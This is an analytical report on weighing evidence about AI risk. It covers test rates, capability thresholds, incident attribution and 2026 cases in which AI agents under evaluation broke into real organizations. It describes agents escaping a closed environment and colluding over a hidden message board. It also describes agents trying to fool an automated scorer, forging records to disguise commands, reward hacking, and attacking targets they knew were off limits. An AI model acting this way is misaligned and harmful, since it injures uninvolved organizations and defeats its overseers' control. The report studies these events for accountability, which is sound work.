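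OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, reports a lower rate from AISI's test. Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%, when the instructions did not specify whether the internet was off limits. The reason for the gap between 12% and 29.2% is unclear, so neither figure can be assumed to be a fixed property of the model. When AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, the count fell to 2 of 500 runs, or 0.4%.

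This is the kind of comparison that Summerfield and colleagues asked for, and it suggests that most of the attacks happened because the model treated whatever the instructions did not forbid as allowed. But in two runs the model ignored an explicit limit, and the headline phrase "despite being told not to" appears to fit those rare runs better than the 29.2%. Astra also often asked the user for permission, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment, and sometimes went ahead. In some of these cases, Astra had already noted in its written reasoning that the reply was automated.

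The main doubt about the result is whether the model would do the same outside a simulation. Astra's written reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the environment. If the model attacks only when it has correctly concluded that nobody can be hurt, the test is much weaker evidence that it would attack real targets. But models from other developers have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their limits. A model that attacks whenever it concludes that it is in a simulation is still dangerous if it is sometimes wrong, and some of the 2026 tests did reach real organizations.

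OpenAI ran its own test of whether models stay within their limits, and the two models ranked in the opposite order from AISI's test. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which the model must retrieve a hidden string of characters, and planted a second copy of the string in surrounding infrastructure that the model had no permission to attack. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Both companies' results can be correct, because the forbidden targets differed and training against cheating may carry over better to one target than to the other. But neither result shows that one model is generally more likely to exceed its authority. OpenAI cautions that zero attacks on two planted services do not establish that Astra will respect every boundary.

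A model can also look safer than it is if it recognizes that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated research task, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Across all of Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation in 41.1% to 50.6% of samples, depending on the effort setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about Astra either way.

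### From a test rate to events in use

Testers can get closer to ordinary use by starting from ordinary tasks. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had each model continue from the same point in the conversation, while another model simulated the tools' responses. A monitor flagged serious misbehavior, defined as something that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one flagged case, Astra was investigating duplicate notifications when it took a secret access key from a running service and used it to read messages in the company's chat program. In another, it altered a safeguard that allowed only code from the main branch to go live.

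Astra received 34 such flags, or 0.063% of tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, or 0.135%. At Astra's rate, a million similar tasks would produce about 630 flags. That rate is far below those in the adversarial tests, mainly because most everyday tasks give a model little reason to break a rule. The flags do not measure harm, since no real system was affected and the monitor can be wrong. The tasks came from OpenAI's own engineers, who use the model differently from the public. The simulation was fairly realistic. When asked to pick the real transcript from a pair, a judging model chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart.

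For rarer behavior, such as blackmail, even 54,218 tasks may not contain one suitable situation. An estimate then has to combine the test rate with other quantities:

> harmful events = sessions × chance that the situation arises × chance that the model acts × chance that safeguards fail

As an invented example, suppose that a model misbehaves in 30% of test runs, that the situation that triggers this behavior arises in 1 of 100,000 real sessions, and that safeguards fail 1 time in 10. In 10 million sessions, the situation arises 100 times. The model misbehaves in 30 of those cases and the safeguards stop 27, which leaves three harmful events. At the same rates, 100 million sessions would produce 30 harmful events.

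The field rate in this example is 0.00003%, a million times lower than the 30% test rate, so a headline that predicted a 30% rate among ordinary users would be badly wrong. The risk still matters, because a popular product could quickly reach 100 million sessions, and 30 people or organizations would then have been harmed.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. The figures in the table are again invented, except the 0.4% in the third row, which matches Astra's rate when AISI's instructions ruled out the internet.

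| Chance that the model acts | Situation arises in | Safeguards fail | Harmful events per 100 million sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 of 100,000 sessions | 1 time in 10 | 30 |
| 30% | 1 of 1,000,000 sessions | 1 time in 10 | 3 |
| 0.4% | 1 of 100,000 sessions | 1 time in 10 | 0.4 |
| 30% | 1 of 100,000 sessions | 1 time in 2 | 150 |

A test measures only the first column, and only for the situation that the testers built. A model that recognizes the test may misbehave more or less often in real use. The second column is usually the least certain, because a developer would have to search real sessions for a situation that may look different each time. Multiplying by the safeguards' average failure rate can also understate the harm. If the model misbehaves mostly when its instructions are unclear, and a monitor also has trouble judging those cases, the safeguards will fail more often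 than average when the model misbehaves.

The calculation assumes that situations arise by chance, so it suits accidents better than crimes. A criminal who wants a model to attack a network creates the situation on purpose and tries again when a safeguard stops him. A better starting point for the network tests is how many people have a motive and can obtain a capable model, and how much each attempt costs them.

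### What a capability threshold asserts

Developers also publish conclusions about dangerous abilities without giving a rate. They set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. OpenAI sets its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework and says that GPT-6 Astra "meets our Critical threshold" for cybersecurity. It means that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

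That is a claim about what the model can do. It does not mean that Astra tends to attack systems unasked, or that anyone has used it for an attack. OpenAI can therefore say without contradiction, in the same document, that Astra has more dangerous abilities than GPT-5.6 Sol and is better aligned, meaning that it more reliably behaves as its developer intends. AISI's supply-chain test gives a reason to doubt that Astra is better aligned, at least in some settings.

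Outside evidence partly supports the claim about Astra's abilities. In AISI's Zero Energy test, GPT-6 Astra got through a hardened network without human help and devised new techniques. But AISI tested one small network with no security team, while OpenAI's definition refers to many well-protected systems.

A developer that says a model "might reach" a threshold, or that this "cannot be ruled out", is claiming only that its evidence does not show that the model falls short. Before Astra's release, OpenAI determined that the model might reach the Critical level and tightened its internal security. To rule a capability out, a developer needs an argument that the model lacks it, and AISI published a template for such "inability" arguments in 2024. The developer may lack that argument because the model came close to success in hard tests, because it passed every available test, or because the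 testing was unfinished. Only the first two reasons provide much information about the model, so a reader needs to know which one applies.

When a developer treats a model as having reached a threshold "as a precaution", it commits to the safeguards that the threshold requires without claiming that the model has the ability. Taking precautions early makes sense when testing is slow and a mistake would be serious, but announcing them is not evidence that the model is dangerous.

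The three kinds of statement also differ in what would prove them wrong. Thorough tests in which the model repeatedly failed would count against the claim that it meets a threshold. They would not make an earlier "cannot be ruled out" false, because that statement described what the developer knew at the time. A promise to apply safeguards as a precaution is broken if the safeguards are missing, whatever the model can do.

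## What evidence shows that an incident happened and that AI caused it?

Tests and capability thresholds concern what a model could do. A report of an AI incident contains two claims, that something happened and that AI caused it, and each needs its own evidence. In October 2026, for example, hackers ruined food at about 700 shops and food businesses in France. The spoiled food is evidence that the businesses' refrigerators failed, but not that the hackers used AI.

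### Evidence that something happened

The weakest evidence that an incident happened is the word of a journalist's unnamed source. In October 2026, Axios reported that leading US banks had found AI agents in customers' accounts, some of which were acting independently of their users' instructions. Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026) relays what an unnamed senior bank official told Axios. But Mediafax's *Marile bănci din SUA blochează accesul agenților AI la conturile clienților*, relaying Reuters, cites another unnamed person who said that Morgan Stanley had found no agents acting without authorization. Both people may be right, since they may have had different banks in mind, but an outsider can't ask either of them what they saw.

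A company's own account is better evidence than an anonymous source's, because the company has put its name to the claim. On the first day of the French attack, CBS News' *Hackers turn up the heat in refrigerators at hundreds of supermarkets* cited an unnamed source who said that the hackers had targeted controllers made by the Danish company Danfoss. Danfoss then confirmed that its products were affected, which is credible because the admission was embarrassing. Danfoss also said that most of the affected equipment was too old to receive security updates. That may well be true, but it shifts some of the blame to the shops, so it needs more checking.

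Confirmation by the victim is usually even stronger evidence, because a victim knows what it lost and has little reason to report a break-in that never happened. Three large French retailers confirmed the attack within a day, but victims often don't know the full extent of an attack at first. KJZZ's *A new cold war* (2026) gives an early count of 150 to 200 Intermarché stores, while CBS News reported at least 300 stores of Intermarché and its Netto brand. The losses are also uncertain. Intermarché said it had lost tens of millions of euros in one day, according to The Korea Times' *France blames Iran for last month's cyberattack on supermarket fridges* (2026), but one supermarket owner gave Reuters a similar figure for the whole country.

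People with no stake in a claim can check it against technical traces. The most useful are indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of an attacker's servers or the digital fingerprints of malicious files, which other organizations can look for in their own records. Some technical evidence is public from the start. Inc. Russia reported that, on the day of the French attack, Baptiste Robert of the company Predicta Lab found 2,752 Danfoss systems that anyone could reach over the internet, 1,590 of them in France. Others could repeat his count, but it doesn't show which systems the hackers entered.

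The best evidence comes from independent investigators with access to logs, as in the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which outside researchers examined. Investigators can use logs to reconstruct the order of events and rule out other explanations, such as a faulty software update. This work takes time. The Paris prosecutor's office at first said only that its inquiry would establish the link between the attack and the reported fires and food losses. Four weeks later, French agencies attributed at least 15 fires to the attack.

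Hackers sometimes claim responsibility for attacks, but ANSSI (2026), France's national cybersecurity agency, warns that these claims are not always truthful. Hackers can gain a reputation by claiming an attack that someone else carried out or that never happened.

### What part AI played

An incident can involve AI in four ways, and the same headline could describe all of them.

| AI's part | Example | What would probably have happened without AI |
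|---|---|---|
| It acted | A coding agent on Replit reportedly deleted a live database | No deletion, since the user had told the agent to change nothing |
| It helped a human attacker | Iranian hackers used ChatGPT to learn about industrial equipment | The hackers could have learned much of the same from manuals, but more slowly |
| It was the target | Criminals used stolen cloud accounts to run language models | No theft of model access, though the criminals might have used the accounts for something else |
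| It was merely present | A shop with an AI chatbot on its website loses its freezers to hackers (an invented case) | The same attack and the same losses |

The best evidence that AI acted or helped is a record of the instructions a model received and the commands it issued. Software on the attacker's machine that sends requests to a model is weaker evidence, because the attacker may have used it for something else. A very fast attack is even weaker evidence. It suggests that nobody typed each command by hand, but conventional hacking programs are also fast.

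AI can cause an incident that might have happened anyway. An agent that deletes a database has caused the deletion, even if a careless employee might have deleted it a week later. Comparing the incident with what would have happened without AI measures how much difference AI made. That comparison has to cover the whole harm, because a group that could have attacked one company without AI might have needed it to attack 30 at once.

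### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its coding agent. In November it published a report on what it called an AI-orchestrated espionage campaign by a group it labeled GTG-1002. Blaze Media's *'Unprecedented': AI company documents startling discovery after thwarting 'sophisticated' cyberattack* summarizes the main claims. The hackers targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic said they succeeded in a small number of cases. It assessed "with high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible.

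The hackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defenses. They then used groups of Claude Code instances in the attack. According to Anthropic, AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical operations, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. Anthropic called the attack the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention".

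The percentage measures the share of operations, not the share of skill or judgment involved. If Claude issued 900 commands and people carried out 100 steps, including choosing the victim and approving the break-in, the attack would be 90% automated by number of operations, even though people made the most important decisions. GTG-1002 falls between the first two rows of the table because Claude acted, but the hackers had chosen the targets and lied to it about the purpose.

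The evidence Anthropic published was mainly a phase-by-phase narrative of the campaign. It did not name the targets or provide indicators of compromise, so security staff elsewhere could not search their own records for the same attackers. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained about this omission and suggested that Anthropic did not want others to check its account. He also expected existing defenses to detect most of the attackers' tools, which were widely available. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else.

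Anthropic also had to correct its announcement, which originally said that the AI had made thousands of requests per second. A day later, Anthropic changed this to thousands of requests, often several per second. The corrected rate is still too fast for a person at a keyboard, but many ordinary scanning programs are faster. The correction is a reason to want the underlying data for the other figures, though it does not undermine the whole account.

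Critics were right that the report gave outsiders little to check, but some of its claims are more credible than others. Anthropic runs Claude, so it could read what the hackers asked for and what Claude did in response. Those records are the best available evidence of AI's part in the incident, and few companies would invent a case in which criminals fooled their product. Anthropic also argued in the report that defenders need AI to counter such attacks, which gave it more reason to exaggerate the degree of automation than to invent the misuse.

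The successful intrusions are less well supported, because the evidence for them is mostly in the victims' networks. Claude's own statements are a poor substitute for that evidence. Anthropic reported that Claude sometimes hallucinated, for instance by presenting public information as a discovery, so the hackers had to check every result it claimed, and anyone reading the logs would have to do the same. Anthropic said it had notified affected organizations and the authorities, so some of them could presumably confirm the break-ins, but it published no statement from a victim.

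Later cases make the account more plausible. RMF24's *„NYT”: Hakerzy powiązani z Chinami użyli AI w atakach na systemy USA* relays a New York Times report that hackers linked to China attacked US systems with Artex, an AI-assisted tool that reportedly automates parts of an attack and can target many organizations at once. China rejects the accusation. Inc. Russia mentions another report that hackers used Artex and Claude agents against South Korean banks. If both reports are accurate, hackers can run campaigns of this kind, but neither is evidence of what happened in 2025 to the 30 targets that Anthropic reported.

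Without Claude, a state-sponsored group could probably have attacked at least some of the same organizations, since most of its tools were already available, but it would have needed more people or more time. The 80% to 90% figure does not show how much more, because an ordinary script might have done some of Claude's operations just as well.

### The French refrigeration attack

In the early hours of October 12, 2026, hackers took control of refrigeration systems across France and triggered the controllers' built-in defrost function, raising temperatures to as much as 50°C for about six hours. Retailers, the manufacturer and prosecutors confirmed the attack almost at once. It was clearly an incident, but nobody had evidence that AI had played a part.

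The Associated Press wrote the next day that it was unclear whether the attack involved AI. It quoted Varun Chandrasekaran, an assistant professor of engineering at the University of Illinois, who said that advances in AI had contributed to a rise in cybersecurity incidents. He also raised the possibility that an AI company's experiment had caused the French attack, as had happened when OpenAI breached an Australian health department website. The Australian case shows that such an accident is possible, but it is not evidence that one caused the French attack.

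On October 22, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, wrote that the French attacks "may have been facilitated by agents". Lawson (2026), in *The Rhetoric of AI Panic*, points out that Marcus linked this claim to a Wikipedia page that did not mention AI agents. Lawson counts the sentence as an example of strategic ambiguity. The word "may" makes the sentence hard to call false, but a writer could say the same of almost any attack whose methods are still unknown, so it gives readers no information about this one.

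Experts told Politico that the hackers had most likely used traditional methods against devices that shops had needlessly connected to the internet. They had good reason to think so, because US authorities had twice warned in 2025 about flaws in a Danfoss controller platform, one of which let intruders bypass the login. Yeni Şafak's *French supermarkets hit by cyberattack on refrigeration systems* quotes Kevin Tellier of the French security company Synacktiv as saying that "a 15-year-old kid could have done this". Xataka's *El riesgo de la IA no va a parecerse a Terminator* reports that smaller attacks on supermarket refrigeration had already occurred in Russia and Israel in 2022.

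These facts are strong evidence that the hackers did not need AI, but weaker evidence that they did not use it, because people also use AI for easy jobs. Xataka argues that such devices were safe for years because attacking them was tedious. An attacker had to find them one by one, understand unfamiliar software and adapt the attack to each version, and AI makes this kind of work easier. This is a reasonable point about the scale of the attack, but an ordinary search engine for connected devices can find thousands of Danfoss systems, and a simple script can send the same command to hundreds of them.

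The security company Claroty tested how much AI could help by using AI tools to reproduce the flaws it had previously found in the Danfoss equipment. This took about 28 minutes and cost roughly six dollars. ynet's *לא רק טילים וכטב"מים* compares this with about half a year for the original research. The comparison probably overstates the gain, since Claroty knew the flaws existed and had published an analysis of them. G4Food's *Securitatea alimentară depinde tot mai mult de IT, învechit* rightly cautions that the test does not show the supermarket hackers worked this way.

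The hackers' identity was also unknown at first. François Deruty, a former operations director at ANSSI, said they could be anyone from a state-sponsored group to a disgruntled student, according to the Los Angeles Times' *French cybersecurity authority warns attack may be ongoing* (2026). On November 9, France blamed Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. France based the accusation on a five-page report from a center that brings together ANSSI, the military cyber command and two intelligence services, according to Computer Crime Research Center's *France Attributes Supermarket Refrigeration Sabotage to Iran's IRGC* (2026).

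French officials cited the servers that the hackers had used, similarities to the unit's earlier attacks, and traces of Farsi. Paris prosecutors added internet addresses linked to devices in Iran. A careful impostor could fake the language and route an attack through Iran, so the servers and the similarities to earlier attacks are stronger evidence, especially together. But outsiders have not been able to check all of this. Reuters could not establish exactly how France had reached its conclusion, according to The New Arab's *France accuses Iran of cyberattack on European fridges*. Iran has denied any role, as it routinely does.

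The attribution is probably correct. If so, it rules out both the disgruntled student and the AI company's experiment, but it does not show whether the Iranian hackers used AI. It also does not cover the second wave of attacks, which hit refrigeration systems in several European countries in early November. That wave used a similar method, but nobody had formally blamed a group for it by late November, according to The Irish Times' *The secretive Iranian cyber unit behind Europe’s freezer hacks* (2026).

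Evidence of the hackers' interest in AI came later. Sabin (2026) reported on December 2, in *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption*, that researchers had found signs that Iranian hackers were turning to AI to attack critical infrastructure. The security company Recorded Future had watched CyberAv3ngers, a name that Shahid Kaveh uses online, for about nine months. According to ynet, the company found signs that the group used LiteLLM, a tool that gives access to many AI models through one interface. ynet also relays a report of possible links between the hackers' attack tools and servers running Claude, but says nobody has proved that the hackers used Claude in the attacks themselves.

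An Israeli security expert told NPR that he thought AI had helped the attackers learn quickly how to disrupt industrial refrigeration. This is an informed opinion about the role in the second row of the table, not a finding from logs. Recorded Future's researchers have not determined whether AI played a part in the European attacks or whether the hackers were preparing for a new one, according to HeadTopics' *نقش هوش مصنوعی در حملات سایبری ایران به زیرساختهای جهانی*. Marcus's suggestion is therefore more plausible than it was in October, at least if he meant that AI helped with the preparation, but it was a guess when he made it and nobody has confirmed it.

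### When AI leaves no trace

Reporters can also make the opposite mistake and conclude that AI was not involved because nobody found signs of it. N1's *Koliko je ranjiva opskrba hranom* said in its headline that the refrigerator hackers had not even needed advanced AI, and reported that experts did not think advanced AI was behind the attack. The experts had told Politico only that traditional methods were most likely.

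A shop's refrigeration controller responds to a defrost command the same way whether a person, a script or an AI agent sent it. The controller's log may record the time and the sender's address, but neither shows how the sender decided what to do. If a hacker asked a chatbot how the controller works and then typed the commands himself, the shop's records would contain no trace of AI.

Some customers give an AI agent their own username and password, which makes it hard for the bank to tell the agent from the customer, Mediafax reports. This can happen even when nobody is trying to hide the agent's involvement. If a strange payment follows, the bank has to work out whether the customer wanted it, the agent exceeded its instructions, or a thief had the password. The login record may look the same in all three cases.

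The clearest traces of AI are usually on the attacker's own machines or in the AI developer's records. Anthropic discovered GTG-1002 because it was monitoring the use of its product. The targets might have seen only familiar hacking tools and an unusually busy intruder. A hacker who runs a downloaded model on his own computer leaves no record with any developer, so investigators would have to seize the computer or find it badly protected.

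A lack of evidence counts more strongly against AI involvement when investigators would have been likely to find traces of it. In an invented example, hackers use AI in 100 of 200 attacks, and investigators find traces in only 20 of those 100. AI played a part in 80 of the 180 attacks without traces, so finding no traces should lower the estimated probability of AI involvement from 50% to about 44%. If investigators would have found traces in 90 of the 100 cases, finding none should lower it to about 9%.

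Most of the evidence that France made public in November would look the same whether or not the hackers used AI. Server addresses, traces of Farsi and a familiar pattern of intrusion help to identify the attackers, but they show little about how the attackers learned to work the controllers. The lack of any sign of AI is therefore only weak evidence that the hackers didn't use it. To find out, investigators would need the contents of the hackers' servers, or AI developers would need to search their own records for questions about Danfoss controllers in the months before the attack.

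## Is a test that breaks into a real organization a scenario or an incident?

Investigators of the French refrigeration attack had no record of what the hackers might have asked an AI model, but a developer has that record when an attack comes from its own test. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that models under test had acted against real organizations. Each test began as an exercise, so it matters what the testers had invented, what was real, what the model had reason to believe, and who was harmed.

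### The Hugging Face breach

On July 16, Hugging Face announced that an intruder had entered part of the production systems that run its live service. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company did not know which model powered the agents or who had launched them. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the intrusion as apparently one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack.

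OpenAI discovered on July 20 that the agents were probably its own. Its staff had found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved and asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the break-in.

The exercise was ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks that OpenAI also used in its later tests of GPT-6 Astra. Each task names the flaw that an agent should exploit to get a hidden string, or flag. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents ran without some of the usual safeguards, in a closed environment with no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal service. On July 8, they exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service to reach the internet.

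The systems the agents reached from there were real. They found Hugging Face users' credentials publicly available online and used them to get into the company's systems between July 11 and 13. They ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for the live service, downloaded four private code repositories and copied private data. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models but had to rebuild the compromised machines and replace credentials. The agents also took over software run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and stored files in someone's account on another service.

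*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) provides the best evidence of what the agents had grounds to believe. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. OpenAI let them examine about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. About 1,200 agents had found a way to leave one another messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

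The instructions made clear that an agent should use only the specified flaw. One agent wrote in its reasoning: "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The investigators found no agent that thought the attack on Hugging Face was an intended part of the task, but they checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for this.

Many of the agents had tasks that they could not complete as intended. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without exploiting the specified flaw, but they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for it. Most of them apparently attacked Hugging Face hoping to learn how to fool this scorer. But OpenAI's setup did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents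 could have passed by submitting the flags they had already calculated.

### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude broke into a real organization's systems.

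All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises with fictional targets, in an environment belonging to Irregular, a company that builds and runs such tests. Anthropic's instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the connection was open because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies.

| Model | Real target | What the model concluded | Known harm |
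|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A company with the same name as the fictional target | It recognized in every run that the company was real, and continued | Claude took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Anyone who installed a malicious package that Claude had published in a public software registry | It considered that the registry might be real, then decided that it was simulated | The package ran on 15 systems, and Claude used a security company's stolen credentials to get further into its systems |
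| An internal research model (one run) | A company that Claude found after scanning about 9,000 targets | It treated the company as simulated, then realized that it was real and stopped | Claude broke into the company's web application |

Claude had better reason than OpenAI's agents to treat its targets as fictional. Anthropic had told Claude they were fictional, and these exercises often include realistic details. Anthropic had also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

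Mythos 5's reasoning was much weaker than its instructions. It wrote early on that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because it did not recognize the authorities that vouch for secure connections and partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. It needed an email address to register with the software registry and a phone number to open an email account, so it tried several ways of getting money for a phone number. Anthropic acknowledges that these efforts fell short of ideal behavior regardless of what the model believed.

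Anthropic had reached two of the three organizations when it published its findings, and neither had noticed the break-in. The public account therefore depends mainly on Anthropic's transcripts, which are good evidence of what Claude did and what it wrote in its reasoning, but less complete on the effects on the victims.

Irregular argued in a statement that the problems only show the need for rigorous testing, according to Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*. That is a fair defense of testing models before release, but it does not excuse the open connection, since checking for one doesn't require a dangerous model. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped reveal the problem.

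### AISI's runs on the live internet

AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately tests models with some safety filters disabled and with internet access, so its agents did not break out of a closed environment or find a connection left open by mistake.

AISI ran its cybersecurity challenges 122 times between July 25 and 28. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, according to AISI's blog post, which Cyber Daily quotes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of the actions to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI noticed the problem when it detected unusual data transfers leaving its systems. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), AISI called the attempts unsuccessful and said that, to the best of its knowledge, they had caused no real-world harm.

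Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they were prohibited from doing online. An agent therefore had grounds to think it could search the web and use public services, but much weaker grounds to think it could act against people who had nothing to do with the exercise.

### Incidents, hazards and exercises

A developer's test can be an incident under the OECD's definition, which covers harm during development, intended or not. The Hugging Face breach is such an incident because agents took private code and data from a company that had not agreed to take part. Unlike Microsoft, which only had to repair a flaw after EchoLeak, Hugging Face also had to recover from a break-in.

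Anthropic's cases with Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 are incidents for the same reason. The internal research model's break-in is harder to classify because Anthropic does not report what the breached company lost, if anything. It is an incident if unauthorized entry into a company's systems counts as harm to its property, which seems reasonable but disputable.

AISI's case is a hazard by the OECD's definition, although AISI calls it an incident. If the attempts failed and harmed nobody, they were near misses. They were still real events, so calling them a threat scenario would be wrong.

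MITRE's labels, "Exercise" and "Incident", are harder to apply because researchers ran these tests but did not choose the victims. A reader who saw only the label "Exercise" would probably assume everyone affected had consented.

### Did the models go rogue?

PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) described OpenAI's models as "rogue", and Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* used the word for AISI's case. A reader could take the word to mean that the models exceeded their permission, or that they were pursuing a purpose of their own.

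OpenAI's agents clearly exceeded their permission. They broke through a barrier to reach the internet, and at least some of them wrote that Hugging Face was off limits. One agent refused to take part and called another agent's actions malicious, according to a passage from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* that a commenter quoted on the forum LessWrong. The refusal suggests that the agents had enough information to recognize the problem.

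The transcripts published in August show agents openly discussing how to cheat. Fortune (2026) had reported on July 29 that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was only completing a task. It cited a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He may well have been right about that, since an agent can know that it is breaking a rule without wanting to do damage.

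The evidence that the agents had a purpose of their own is weaker, because they were mostly trying to get a passing score. But some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. One agent with a large budget left reasoned that ending its run early would help "the team" but forfeit its own chance. Taking such risks goes beyond trying too hard at an assigned task. The agents may have learned to do this in training, since OpenAI had trained its models to work together when they had a tool for doing so.

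Other observers stressed human error. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance, and OpenAI's own chronology supports this criticism:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and found cases of forbidden internet access.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
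- On July 4, the agents' heavy traffic brought down the software service. Investigators then found that someone had taken administrator control of it, and OpenAI later established that agents had done so.
- On July 7, after repairs, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. Agents reached the internet again the next day.

These mistakes explain why nobody stopped the agents in time, but not why the agents attacked. OpenAI's description of their training partly explains the attack. In some training tasks, agents received a reward after exploiting their environment in ways OpenAI had not intended, and this behavior became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model. So human error helped produce the models' behavior, and the two explanations are compatible.

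Human error explains more of Anthropic's cases. Claude did not have to break out of anything, and its instructions were false. Anthropic concluded that the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs a model during a test). This conclusion fits the internal research model best, because that model stopped when it realized that its target was real. It fits Opus 4.7 worst, because that model did not stop in any of its four runs, although it reasoned in only two of them that the real company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic also has an interest in this conclusion, since customers are likely to worry less about a wrong network setting than about a model that ignores evidence of harm.

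AISI's case partly supports both explanations. The agents had permission to use the internet, so they did not breach any containment, and AISI could have given them clearer limits. But most of the 122 runs involved no unsanctioned action, so vague instructions did not make such behavior inevitable. Agents also rarely need to deceive anyone to do what they are permitted to do, and Scientific American noted that the report mentioned "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours".

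### Doubts about the investigations

Some critics distrust the investigations, and Out-Law reports that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt. A stunt is implausible for the Hugging Face breach because Hugging Face had announced the intrusion and gone to law enforcement before OpenAI connected it to its own test. Hugging Face would have had to take part in the stunt.

There are better reasons to question the outside investigation's independence. OpenAI set the dates that Wijk and colleagues could examine, agreed with them on seven questions, and could remove non-public information from their report. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. A commenter on LessWrong called the terms extremely restrictive and asked for the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a plane crash. Wijk and colleagues disclose that they did not want to discourage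 companies from inviting outsiders in future and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

Their method also had a serious weakness. The transcripts were too long to read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made several errors that they did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. At least 96 transcripts also contained false records, which agents had created while testing ways to disguise their commands. All the examples the investigators found were small and obvious.

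These problems cast little doubt on the break-in, since Hugging Face had its own log of more than 17,000 events, but they make the agents' motives less certain. OpenAI wrote that the agents were trying to find the solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues concluded that they mainly wanted information about the scorer. In a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack, the investigators classified about 60% as mainly wanting to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30% as mainly wanting solutions or other agents' transcripts. They did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and they warn that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

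Outsiders had examined Anthropic's cases even less when it published its account. Anthropic was still discussing a review with METR, and it had promised to release one lightly redacted transcript, from the Mythos 5 run. Its report of what Claude did is credible because it embarrasses the company, but outsiders need to check its judgment about the cause.

### Why the cases give no rate for ordinary use

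Agents took unsanctioned action in 8.2% of AISI's runs, while 0.004% of the runs that Anthropic reviewed led to a break-in. Mythos 5 was involved in both cases, but AISI's figure is about 1,900 times higher. AISI counted failed attempts and gave its agents internet access on purpose. Anthropic counted successful break-ins out of all runs in which Claude could have obtained access, whether or not it did. Neither figure applies to customers, who mostly don't ask for a hacking exercise and who use models with more safeguards.

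The roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face do not provide a rate either. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never joined the message board. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part, many soon after one agent posted a working method. Their decisions were not independent, so they are weak evidence of what an agent would do alone.

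In *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler similarly argues that the first two companies' disclosures do not establish an industry pattern but do show that the risk is no longer hypothetical.

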